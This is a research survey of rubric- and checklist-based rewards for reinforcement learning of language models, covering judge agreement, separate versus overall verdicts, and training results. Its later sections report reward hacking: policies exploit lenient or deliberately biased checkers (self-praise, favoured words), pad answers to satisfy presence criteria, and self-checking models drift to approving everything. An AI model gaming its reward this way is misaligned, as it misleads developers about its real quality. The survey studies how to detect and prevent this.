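The best evidence about individual items comes from marking content against a list. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined 631 German answers by university students to four economics and four medical tasks. Two to five trained raters had marked each answer, mostly with yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters.

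| What the raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer names a particular emergency measure for breathing problems on Mount Everest (seven items) | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| Whether it gives arguments for and against (four tasks) | 0.20 to 0.63 |
| Whether it reaches a clear conclusion (four tasks) | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| How coherent it is, from 0 to 3 (eight tasks) | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Average of all the items (eight tasks) | 0.57 to 0.75 |

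Required content can be split well into yes-or-no items when each item names exactly what the answer should contain, but raters can still disagree about a vague item. On a task about nudging people to save energy, the raters all agreed on only 29% of the answers when judging whether there was a clear conclusion. One rater accounted for much of this disagreement, apparently because that rater had a different idea of what counts as a conclusion. The average of all the items was more consistent across raters than most single items, since disagreements on separate items can partly cancel out.

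Baumartz and colleagues found that, for 91 of the 103 measures (including the eight averages), at least one combination of model and prompt could replace a human rater without lowering agreement. But they tried hundreds of combinations, and only 14.6% of the individual tests met that standard. The standard is also easy to meet where the human raters already disagreed.

The presence of evidence also splits well into yes-or-no items, because a grader can point to the sentence that contains it. People may still disagree about whether a sentence counts as evidence, as they did about arguments for and against, so an item such as "cites the cost of the wind turbines" should work better than "supports its claims".

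Coherence and style are harder to split because they depend on how the parts of an essay fit together. Hong and colleagues sorted their items by how much text is needed as evidence for each. A single sentence can show a claim, an example or a grammatical error, but organization and coherence need at least a paragraph, and tone and flow need the whole text. When they converted the ASAP 2.0 rubric three times, an average of only six of the 20 items could be judged from a single sentence.

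An essay could have a thesis, linking words and one topic per paragraph and still argue in circles. One judgement of the whole text may measure coherence better than a list of such features. In ELLIPSE, Kucia and colleagues' best model agreed with people most on cohesion, at 0.566. A reward for essays could therefore use yes-or-no items for content and evidence, and a separate rating for coherence.

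## Comparison with a single overall judgement

Most of the essay studies tested whether a checklist brings a model's grades closer to people's. For training, the important question is whether a policy rewarded through separate verdicts writes better answers than one rewarded through an overall judgement. Experiments on this question often both give the judge a list of propositions and have it return a verdict on each one instead of a single score. These changes can be separated, because a judge can read the list and still give one score. The evidence for using a list is stronger than the evidence for splitting the verdicts.

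### Less noise, but credit for incomplete answers

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) worked out when separate verdicts give the policy a more accurate update than one pass-or-fail verdict. Their method, Soft-RLVR, sets the reward to the share of propositions that a checker accepts.

The developer is assumed to want answers that satisfy all $K$ propositions, so the ideal reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one. A holistic judge passes a complete answer with probability $p$ and rejects an incomplete one with probability $q$. A checker passes a satisfied proposition with probability $p'$ and rejects an unsatisfied one with probability $q'$. The quantity $\alpha' = p' + q' - 1$ measures how well the checker distinguishes satisfied propositions from unsatisfied ones. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether the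 proposition is satisfied.

Averaging reduces noise. A verdict that comes out "yes" with probability $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is never more than 1/4. The average of $K$ independent verdicts therefore has a variance of at most

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{4K},$$

or 0.05 for five propositions.

But the average also gives credit to incomplete answers. Let $\Delta$ be the share of propositions that an incomplete answer satisfies. The checker accepts those with probability $p'$ and wrongly accepts the others with probability $1-q'$, so the average reward is

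$$\Delta p' + (1-\Delta)(1-q') = 1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta.$$

The ideal reward is 0, so all of this counts as error. The mean squared error is the square of this average plus the variance. A holistic judge has a squared error of 1 when it passes an incomplete answer and 0 when it rejects it, which averages $1-q$. On incomplete answers, separate verdicts are therefore certain to be at least as accurate if

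$$(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q.$$

On complete answers it is enough that $p' \ge p$. (Dash and colleagues measure the error in the policy's update, but the same factor multiplies both sides and cancels.)

An untrained policy answered prompts whose requirements a program can check. These quantities were then estimated by comparing a model's verdicts on the answers with the program's. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, $q$ was 0.662, $q'$ was 0.717 and $\alpha'$ was 0.590. The table applies these values to a list of five propositions.

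| Propositions satisfied | Average reward from separate verdicts | Squared error, at most | Holistic judge's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The condition holds until $\Delta$ reaches about 0.43, so it covers an answer that satisfies two of the five propositions but not one that satisfies three. A longer list raises this limit only slightly. Ten propositions would raise it to 0.47, and no number of propositions could raise it past 0.51, because beyond that point the squared average is too large even without noise.

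Dash and colleagues also report that a related condition, which leaves out the noise, held for 81.5% of the answers. With these values, an incomplete answer meets the condition only if it satisfies less than a tenth of its requirements, so most of the 81.5% must be complete answers.

On complete answers, the separate verdicts had a squared error of about 0.04, against 0.52 for the holistic judge, which rejected more than half of those answers. Some of those rejections were reasonable. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books and a set closing phrase. The program checks only the number of items and the phrase, while a judge reading the whole answer might reject *1984* as political fiction.

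The analysis also treats any credit for an incomplete answer as error. This suits a request for exactly three bullet points, which is either met or not. But an interpretation of the office picture that identifies the worker and misses the overwork is better than one that mentions only a plant, and a developer would probably want to reward it more.

The condition is also stricter than GRPO requires, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group. With the values above, separate verdicts give a complete answer an average reward of 0.87 and an answer that satisfies four of five propositions an average of 0.76, a gap of 0.12. The standard deviation of each reward is about 0.15. A holistic judge gives the same two answers averages of 0.48 and 0.34, a gap of 0.14, but with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The separate verdicts would therefore rank these two answers correctly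 more often, even though the formula gives them lower accuracy on the incomplete answer.

### When the checker's errors are correlated

Both calculations assume that the checker's mistakes are independent. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of $\gamma$, the limit on the variance rises from $1/(4K)$ to

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\gamma}{4K}.$$

With five propositions and a correlation of $\gamma = 0.5$, the upper limit on the variance of the average verdict is 0.15 instead of 0.05, and the five verdicts reduce noise only as much as 1.7 independent ones would. The largest $\Delta$ that meets the condition falls from 0.43 to 0.26, so the guarantee now covers an answer that satisfies one of the five propositions, but not an answer that satisfies two. Adding propositions can't bring the variance limit below $\gamma/4$.

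Errors in judging interpretations are probably correlated. Suppose the rollout is "this desk has seen better days". A checker that generously takes this to be about a worker may well also find exhaustion and a sombre tone in it, so that one misreading produces three wrong verdicts. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) likewise notes that independent noise averages out across criteria but systematic or correlated errors do not.

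Unequal weights also reduce the benefit, though less. A weighted average of independent verdicts has the same variance as an equally weighted average of $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ verdicts. The six weights used earlier for the office picture (3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1) give 100/20 = 5, so their weighted average has the same variance as an equally weighted average of five verdicts.

Averaging several judges' scores doesn't reliably help either. *Judging the Judges* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average did no better than the best single judge. An average that gave more weight to confident judges and left out rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any individual judge.

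### A test on instructions that a program can check

Dash and colleagues then trained policies with both kinds of reward. They used GRPO on Cohere's Command R7B, with 56,339 prompts that contain requirements such as length, keywords and format. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt before training, usually with five to eight items, and the checker judged one item at a time. They tested the policies on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with the same kinds of requirements.

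| Reward | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| One overall verdict | 80.8 | 85.6 |
| Share of items satisfied | 84.2 | 85.0 |

A policy trained with the program's own verdicts reached 88.9.

Splitting the verdict added 3.4 points with the smaller judge but made no real difference with the larger one, where the 0.6-point difference amounts to about three prompts out of 541. The theory roughly predicts this, because the larger model was better at overall verdicts ($p+q-1$ rose from 0.139 to 0.261) but no better at separate ones ($\alpha'$ went from 0.590 to 0.572). However, the larger model's separate verdicts were still much more accurate than its overall ones by this measure, so the measure seems to leave out something that made its overall verdicts useful for training.

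Splitting still had an advantage in mathematics, which the training data did not include. With the larger judge, the policy trained on separate verdicts scored 90.2 on the MATH500 test, compared with 88.0 after training on overall verdicts and 87.6 before training. Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit gives more informative feedback, but they did not test this explanation.

They also varied the checklist and the checker separately, in shorter runs of 200 steps.

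| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as checker | GPT-OSS-120B as checker |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements, from the data set | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The checklist mattered at least as much as the checker. With the true requirements, the two checkers were less than a point apart, and the smaller one did better than the larger one did with DeepSeek-R1's lists. The program reached 87.2 after the same number of steps. But a good list was not enough when the checker was very weak. When the untrained policy checked its own answers against DeepSeek-R1's lists, it scored 73.8 after training, so it had learned nothing useful.

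All of this evidence comes from instructions with rule-based ground truth, which Dash and colleagues chose so that they could measure the checker's errors exactly. The meaning of a wilted plant in a picture has no set of true requirements, and even the best available list is one reading of the picture. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may not divide into separate pass-or-fail items at all. Their results are good evidence that splitting helps a weak checker when the parts of a task are separate, but they are only suggestive for interpretations.

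### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues studied questions in medicine and science, where answers often have no single correct wording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 questions in each field, sampling 16 rollouts per question. OpenAI models used reference answers to write an average of 7.5 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rollouts during training.

"Rubrics as Rewards" tests two ways of using lists of criteria. In the explicit version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list, including the importance labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

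On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher than training with an overall rating and no list. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. Both gains are relative, not in percentage points. The best version overall was the implicit one, in which the judge still gives a single score, so the best-known result for this kind of reward supports giving the judge a list, not splitting its verdict. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret.

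A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than lists written for each question.

A smaller experiment can separate the value of the list from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge gave one overall score in every case.

| What the judge read besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
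|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A list that people wrote | 34.8% |

Access to the reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best row, and turning the reference into a list accounts for the other 4.2. Lists written by people were no better than the model's.

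HealthBench suits this method because it grades answers against lists of criteria much like those used in training. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller. Small differences between versions may not be meaningful. Apparently identical settings gave 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another, where removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

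Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different sizes. The scores below compare two conditions in which the judge gave a single overall rating, either without a list or after reading it.

| Judge | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |

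The smallest judge gained most, which fits Dash and colleagues' result, but the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so the gain does not shrink steadily as judges get larger. A test without training provides better evidence. Judges had to score a clinician-approved medical answer above a version that a model had deliberately made worse. Over about 3,000 pairs, the list made judges of every size more accurate and helped small ones most.

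### Checklists and reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, scored each requirement separately. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each of 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. The same model then rated answers from 0 to 100 on every item, rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts, and 25 such ratings were averaged to reduce noise. Where code could check a requirement, such as the number of commas, its result counted too. The weighted average across items determined which of two answers was better, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to prefer that answer with direct preference optimization instead of GRPO.

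In one of two especially relevant alternatives, the same 72-billion-parameter judge gave an overall score without a checklist, again averaged over 25 samples. The other used Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences that was among the best available at the time.

| Test | Before training | Same judge, overall score | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (whole prompts, lenient matching) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
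| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

With the same judge, training on the overall score made the policy slightly worse on all five tests, while training on the checklist made it better on all five. The difference is clear, but the comparison can't show whether it came from giving the judge the checklist or from having it judge each item separately, because no version had the judge read the checklist and give one overall score.

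The checklist beat the reward model on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer meets explicit requirements. The reward model did better on the last two, which use general requests, and it won by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. "What does this picture mean?" seems closer to a general request than to one with countable constraints, so for interpretations, the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title.

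Skywork was also much better than the checklist at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. Yet training with Skywork produced a worse policy than training with the checklist on all three instruction tests, and on FollowBench that policy did worse than the untrained model. A judge's agreement with people is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it will work for training. This caveat applies to the essay studies, most of which measured only agreement.

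The quality of the list also mattered here. The best lists came from a model that first saw several answers of varying quality and named the ways they could fail. Lists written from the request alone lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 72.8.

### Studies in which an overall score won

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of every criterion the same and changed only how it converted the verdicts into a reward, a comparison missing from the checklist study. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions three times for each reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly says to seek emergency care.

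| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The overall score did better than the sum on both measures. A sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can count as much as the correct decision about whether a patient needs to go to hospital, and the model can already write the reminder. A judge reading the whole list of criteria can give a low score to an answer that gets the main decision wrong, whatever else it contains.

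This is the drawback of partial credit that Dash and colleagues describe, but their formula underestimates it during training. The formula applies to a fixed answer, while a policy in training can move towards whichever incomplete answers earn the most reward.

Appropriateness still fell well below its starting value with the overall score. The result also held in dialogue, but less clearly in science, where the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of the lost appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for a method that rewrote the criteria as a few larger requirements. Scientific criteria often require whole derivations, and a long list of them may be too much for a judge to weigh at once.

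Scoring the overall judgement on a scale also made a difference. When the researchers merged the rewritten requirements into a single pass-or-fail verdict, about two-thirds of the groups had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. Appropriateness was as good, at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5.

*When Rubrics Fail* found that training with one overall score worked better than training with separate pass-or-fail criteria on an image task. The model had to generate a picture of a person wearing a given garment, and the results are weighted counts of errors, so lower is better. When the garment was photographed lying flat, the overall score reduced the count from the untrained model's 6.02 to 5.37, and the separate criteria reduced it to 5.60. When the garment was photographed on another person, the overall score reduced the count from 5.49 to 5.28, while the separate criteria raised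 it to 5.53. A judge from a different company ranked the two rewards in the same order.

The researchers blame mistakes that accumulate over many binary verdicts, and criteria too general to catch the faults of a particular picture. The criteria are too general because the task has no reference answer to base them on. Propositions about the office picture come from a reference interpretation, so they should be less prone to this problem. This is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that their lists were nearly four points less effective when the model wrote them without a reference.

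### Creative writing

The result from the task most similar to interpretation, writing short fiction, favours separate criteria. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on this task in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They argue that when a judge combines many criteria into one score, it is hard to identify from that score which criteria the policy has improved on.

In their method, an untrained copy of the policy compares two stories on one criterion at a time. With $G$ stories in a group, story $i$ gets the reward

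$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j},$$

where $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training starts with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest.

The baseline used an overall score from a judge that read the complete list. On FictionBench, the baseline's stories beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the new method. The baseline stopped improving after a few hundred steps, while the new method was still improving after 1,000. People preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is more convincing than most of the evidence on this subject because it doesn't depend on a model's ratings. On a second writing test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3,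 up from 77.0.

But the experiment changes three things at once: it separates the criteria, compares stories instead of scoring them, and introduces the criteria gradually. The last two may explain most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues stress that it is easier to say which of two stories is better than to score each one, and that a changing target is harder to exploit. For pictures, one could compare two rollouts on a question such as "Which explains the empty chair better?" The stored interpretation would then not have to be the only acceptable one.

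### Cost and ease of inspection

An overall score takes one judge call per rollout, whether or not the judge is given a list of propositions. For eight rollouts and the six propositions about the office picture, overall scoring takes 8 calls and judging each proposition separately takes 48. Comparing every pair of rollouts on every proposition takes 168, because eight rollouts form 28 pairs. Asking for all the verdicts on a rollout in one call reduces the total to 8, with little or no loss of accuracy according to Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison.

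Repeated sampling adds computing time. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on eight H100 processors to grade answers with 25 samples per item, and about 3 hours to train each model. Using three samples per item cut grading to 32 hours. The resulting policies did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but their gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

Another way to save calls is to skip propositions that reveal little. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality $\theta$ satisfies proposition $k$ is

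$$P_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_k(\theta - b_k)}},$$

where $b_k$ is the proposition's difficulty and $a_k$ measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward comes from an estimate of $\theta$, not from a sum of points, so two answers that satisfy the same number of propositions can get different rewards. This gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO on the harder medical and scientific criteria, and the method can also work with fewer calls.

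It assumes, however, that all the propositions measure one underlying quality, and that a better answer is more likely to satisfy each of them. A rival reading violates this assumption. For example, an excellent account of the office as a company in decline is less likely than a mediocre account of overwork to say that the plant represents a worker.

Separate verdicts are easier to inspect than a single overall one. In their survey of grading schemes, Chen and colleagues say that a single score does not show why it was given and cannot support a detailed diagnosis, although they add that splitting is not always better. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Their overall judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of nonsense in several languages. The same model using the checklist gave the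 translation 95.2 and the nonsense 0. Huang and colleagues' pilot study with two images of a bench showed a similar failure.

If an answer interpreted the office picture as showing a company in decline, the verdicts would show that it failed only on the propositions about the worker. A developer who saw this pattern in several rollouts might realise that the reference interpretation was too narrow, which they could not tell from scores of 5 out of 10.

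Separate verdicts benefit the developer more than the policy. As *Rubric-Grounded RL* points out, GRPO receives one number per answer, however the judge produces it. A developer could therefore ask for the separate verdicts and an overall score in the same call, train on the score and keep the verdicts for inspection. None of these studies tried that. The verdicts might not explain the score, but a large disagreement between the verdicts and the score would identify answers that a person should read.

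## How training exploits propositions and checkers

Separate verdicts are useful for inspection only while they are correct, and training tends to make them less reliable. GRPO reinforces whatever earns reward, including answers that earn it by mistake. The checker may pass an answer that doesn't satisfy a proposition. Even when every verdict is correct, a worse answer can get a higher reward if the list of propositions omits something important. Improving the checker doesn't fix an incomplete list, so it helps to measure the two problems separately.

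### When the checker passes too much

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. In each field, they trained the policy once with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same lists, but their grades were not used in training.

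On the untrained model's answers, the weak checker agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong checker agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Undeserved passes made up 10.3% of the weak checker's medical verdicts. Because the untrained model earned only about a quarter of the available reward by the panel's count, roughly a third of the passes it received from this checker were undeserved.

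Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the checker credits criterion $k$ now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With the weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak checker.

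The share could rise even if the policy found no new tricks, because some verdicts change by chance from one test to the next, and these changes make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. The rewards are clearer evidence. In medicine, the weak checker's reward kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

HealthBench scores, which neither the checker nor the panel assigned, followed the same pattern. With the weak checker, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper says the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but these figures give about a fifth.) With the strong checker, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

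The decline can be much steeper. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers separately. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research, Sonnet's score for their largest policy peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and fell to about 46 by step 600. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues measured with their training judge may also include credit that a stronger judge would not give.

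### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the office picture.

| Mistake | Share | Proposition | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound item | 36.0% | The plant represents a worker exhausted by overwork. | "The plant stands for a worker." |
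| Inferring something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The wilted plant represents an office worker. | "This desk has seen better days." |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork. | "The picture is about workloads in modern offices." |

These shares hardly changed during training and hardly differed between the two fields or the two checkers, although the weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the other. Better instructions may not help much, because the grading prompt already required both checkers to pass an item only if the answer met every part of it.

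Unstated content is probably a bigger problem for interpretations than for medical advice, because a good interpretation of a picture often leaves things implied. A checker strict enough to reject "this desk has seen better days" might also reject "whoever sits here is burning out".

### Planting a bias on purpose

An ordinary checker has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a checker. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus of 0.5 for answers that had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. They tried each bias on two data sets, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

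Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Biases this strong are probably uncommon in practice, but the experiment shows that a bias in the checker can cause this harm.

The policy began to exploit some biases much later than others. On the instruction-following data, it started exploiting the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues compared these times with how often each feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. The odds ratios were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. So the policy was quickest to exploit the feature that good answers already tended to have. If the same holds for interpretations, the policy could exploit a checker that overvalues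 the word "burnout" early in training, because many good answers about the office picture would use that word.

### When the list leaves out what matters

To study incomplete lists, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong checker with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the lists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the lists, on a scale from 1 to 7.

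| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the lists of criteria gave 90.2% of the total weight to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% to the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

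When the policy satisfied more presence criteria on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false did not (−0.01). Longer answers contained more claims that could be wrong, but each claim does not seem to have become more likely to be false.

The 78.4% partly reflects the judges' instructions, which tied factual correctness to the number of errors, so five false claims earned the lowest rating whatever the answer's length. The judges also had to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. These rules are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the shorter original answers. No people took part in this comparison, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, though all three judges agreed on its direction.

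The reversal was milder on HealthBench prompts, whose lists give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding things. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when they had the lists and the original on 57% when they didn't. But the trained policy was the same, so the result doesn't show that training on more balanced lists would have produced better answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

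The six propositions about the office picture are better balanced, with 3 of their 10 points for avoiding false claims. They still have a loophole because they were written for answers that give a single interpretation. A policy could output, "The plant may stand for an overworked employee, a company in decline or a dying planet." A checker might well pass the propositions about the worker and overwork, and none of the false propositions covers companies or planets. An extra item requiring one main interpretation would help.

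### When a model checks its own answers

Using the policy as its own checker removes the need for a second model, but it lets the policy raise its reward by becoming a more lenient checker. When Dash and colleagues tried this on their instruction-following task, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps as the model drifted towards answering "yes" to every item.

Using the same model to write and check answers causes two problems. First, the checker shares the policy's blind spots. If the model thinks "worn out" is enough to convey overwork when it writes an answer, it will probably think so when it checks the answer too. Second, because both tasks use the same parameters, an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the checker more likely to output "yes", and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

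Sharing parameters is probably the main cause of the collapse, because the untrained policy did no damage when used as a fixed checker, though it brought no improvement either. A fixed copy of the model can even be useful. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. In one version, a fixed copy of the starting model wrote the criteria and judged the reports. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when OpenAI models did both jobs.

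To make self-checking more stable, Dash and colleagues sampled several verdicts for each item and used the share of "yes" votes. They also trained the model as a checker. Some of the examples came from a set with known labels, and others were the model's own recent answers, labelled by its votes when at least 75% or at most 37.5% were "yes". Finally, they subtracted a penalty for "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one item. The whole objective is

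$$J = J_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{checking}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{yes}},$$

where $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the weights of the checker training and the penalty.

| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known labels, three votes, heavy penalty ($\lambda_p = 0.5$) | 74.8 |
| Known labels, three votes, light penalty ($\lambda_p = 0.1$) | 75.6 |
| Recent answers added, three votes | 76.3 |
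| Recent answers added, eight votes | 77.0 |

The penalty also discourages correct verdicts. If an answer satisfies four of five items, the penalty counts the correct "yes" votes on those four as well, which may be why the heavier penalty did worse.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they show that the measures helped early in training but not whether the measures would prevent a collapse at step 400. A separate checker, GPT-OSS-20B, also did much better, reaching 84.2 after 500 steps. For interpretations, people would have to supply the known labels, which would remove part of the saving.

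### Narrower propositions and stronger checkers

The largest group of mistakes involved compound items, so an obvious remedy is to put only one claim in each proposition. Dash and colleagues give "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" as an example of an item that needs splitting. Mahmoud and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for this remedy, since they classified the mistakes but did not repeat the training with split criteria. Even if splitting removed every mistake of this kind, 64% of the undeserved credits would remain.

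*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that adding up separate verdicts also lets a policy earn reward while missing the important points. To avoid both problems, the checker could judge related claims separately, and a program could give credit only if all of them pass.

The evidence for using a stronger checker is more direct, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the checker. With the stronger one, overall quality in the ratings without lists fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

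GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini, but a smaller model can also be a good checker. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts and 90.8% of scientific ones, nearly as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B but agreed on only 61.9% and 67.5%. It therefore helps to test several candidates before choosing one.

A small difference between checkers on such a test can lead to a large difference in training. On 100 expert-labelled medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a measure that averages accuracy on passes and failures. In training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits. The labelled answers came from older models that had never trained against either checker, while a policy in training keeps moving towards answers that its checker misjudges.

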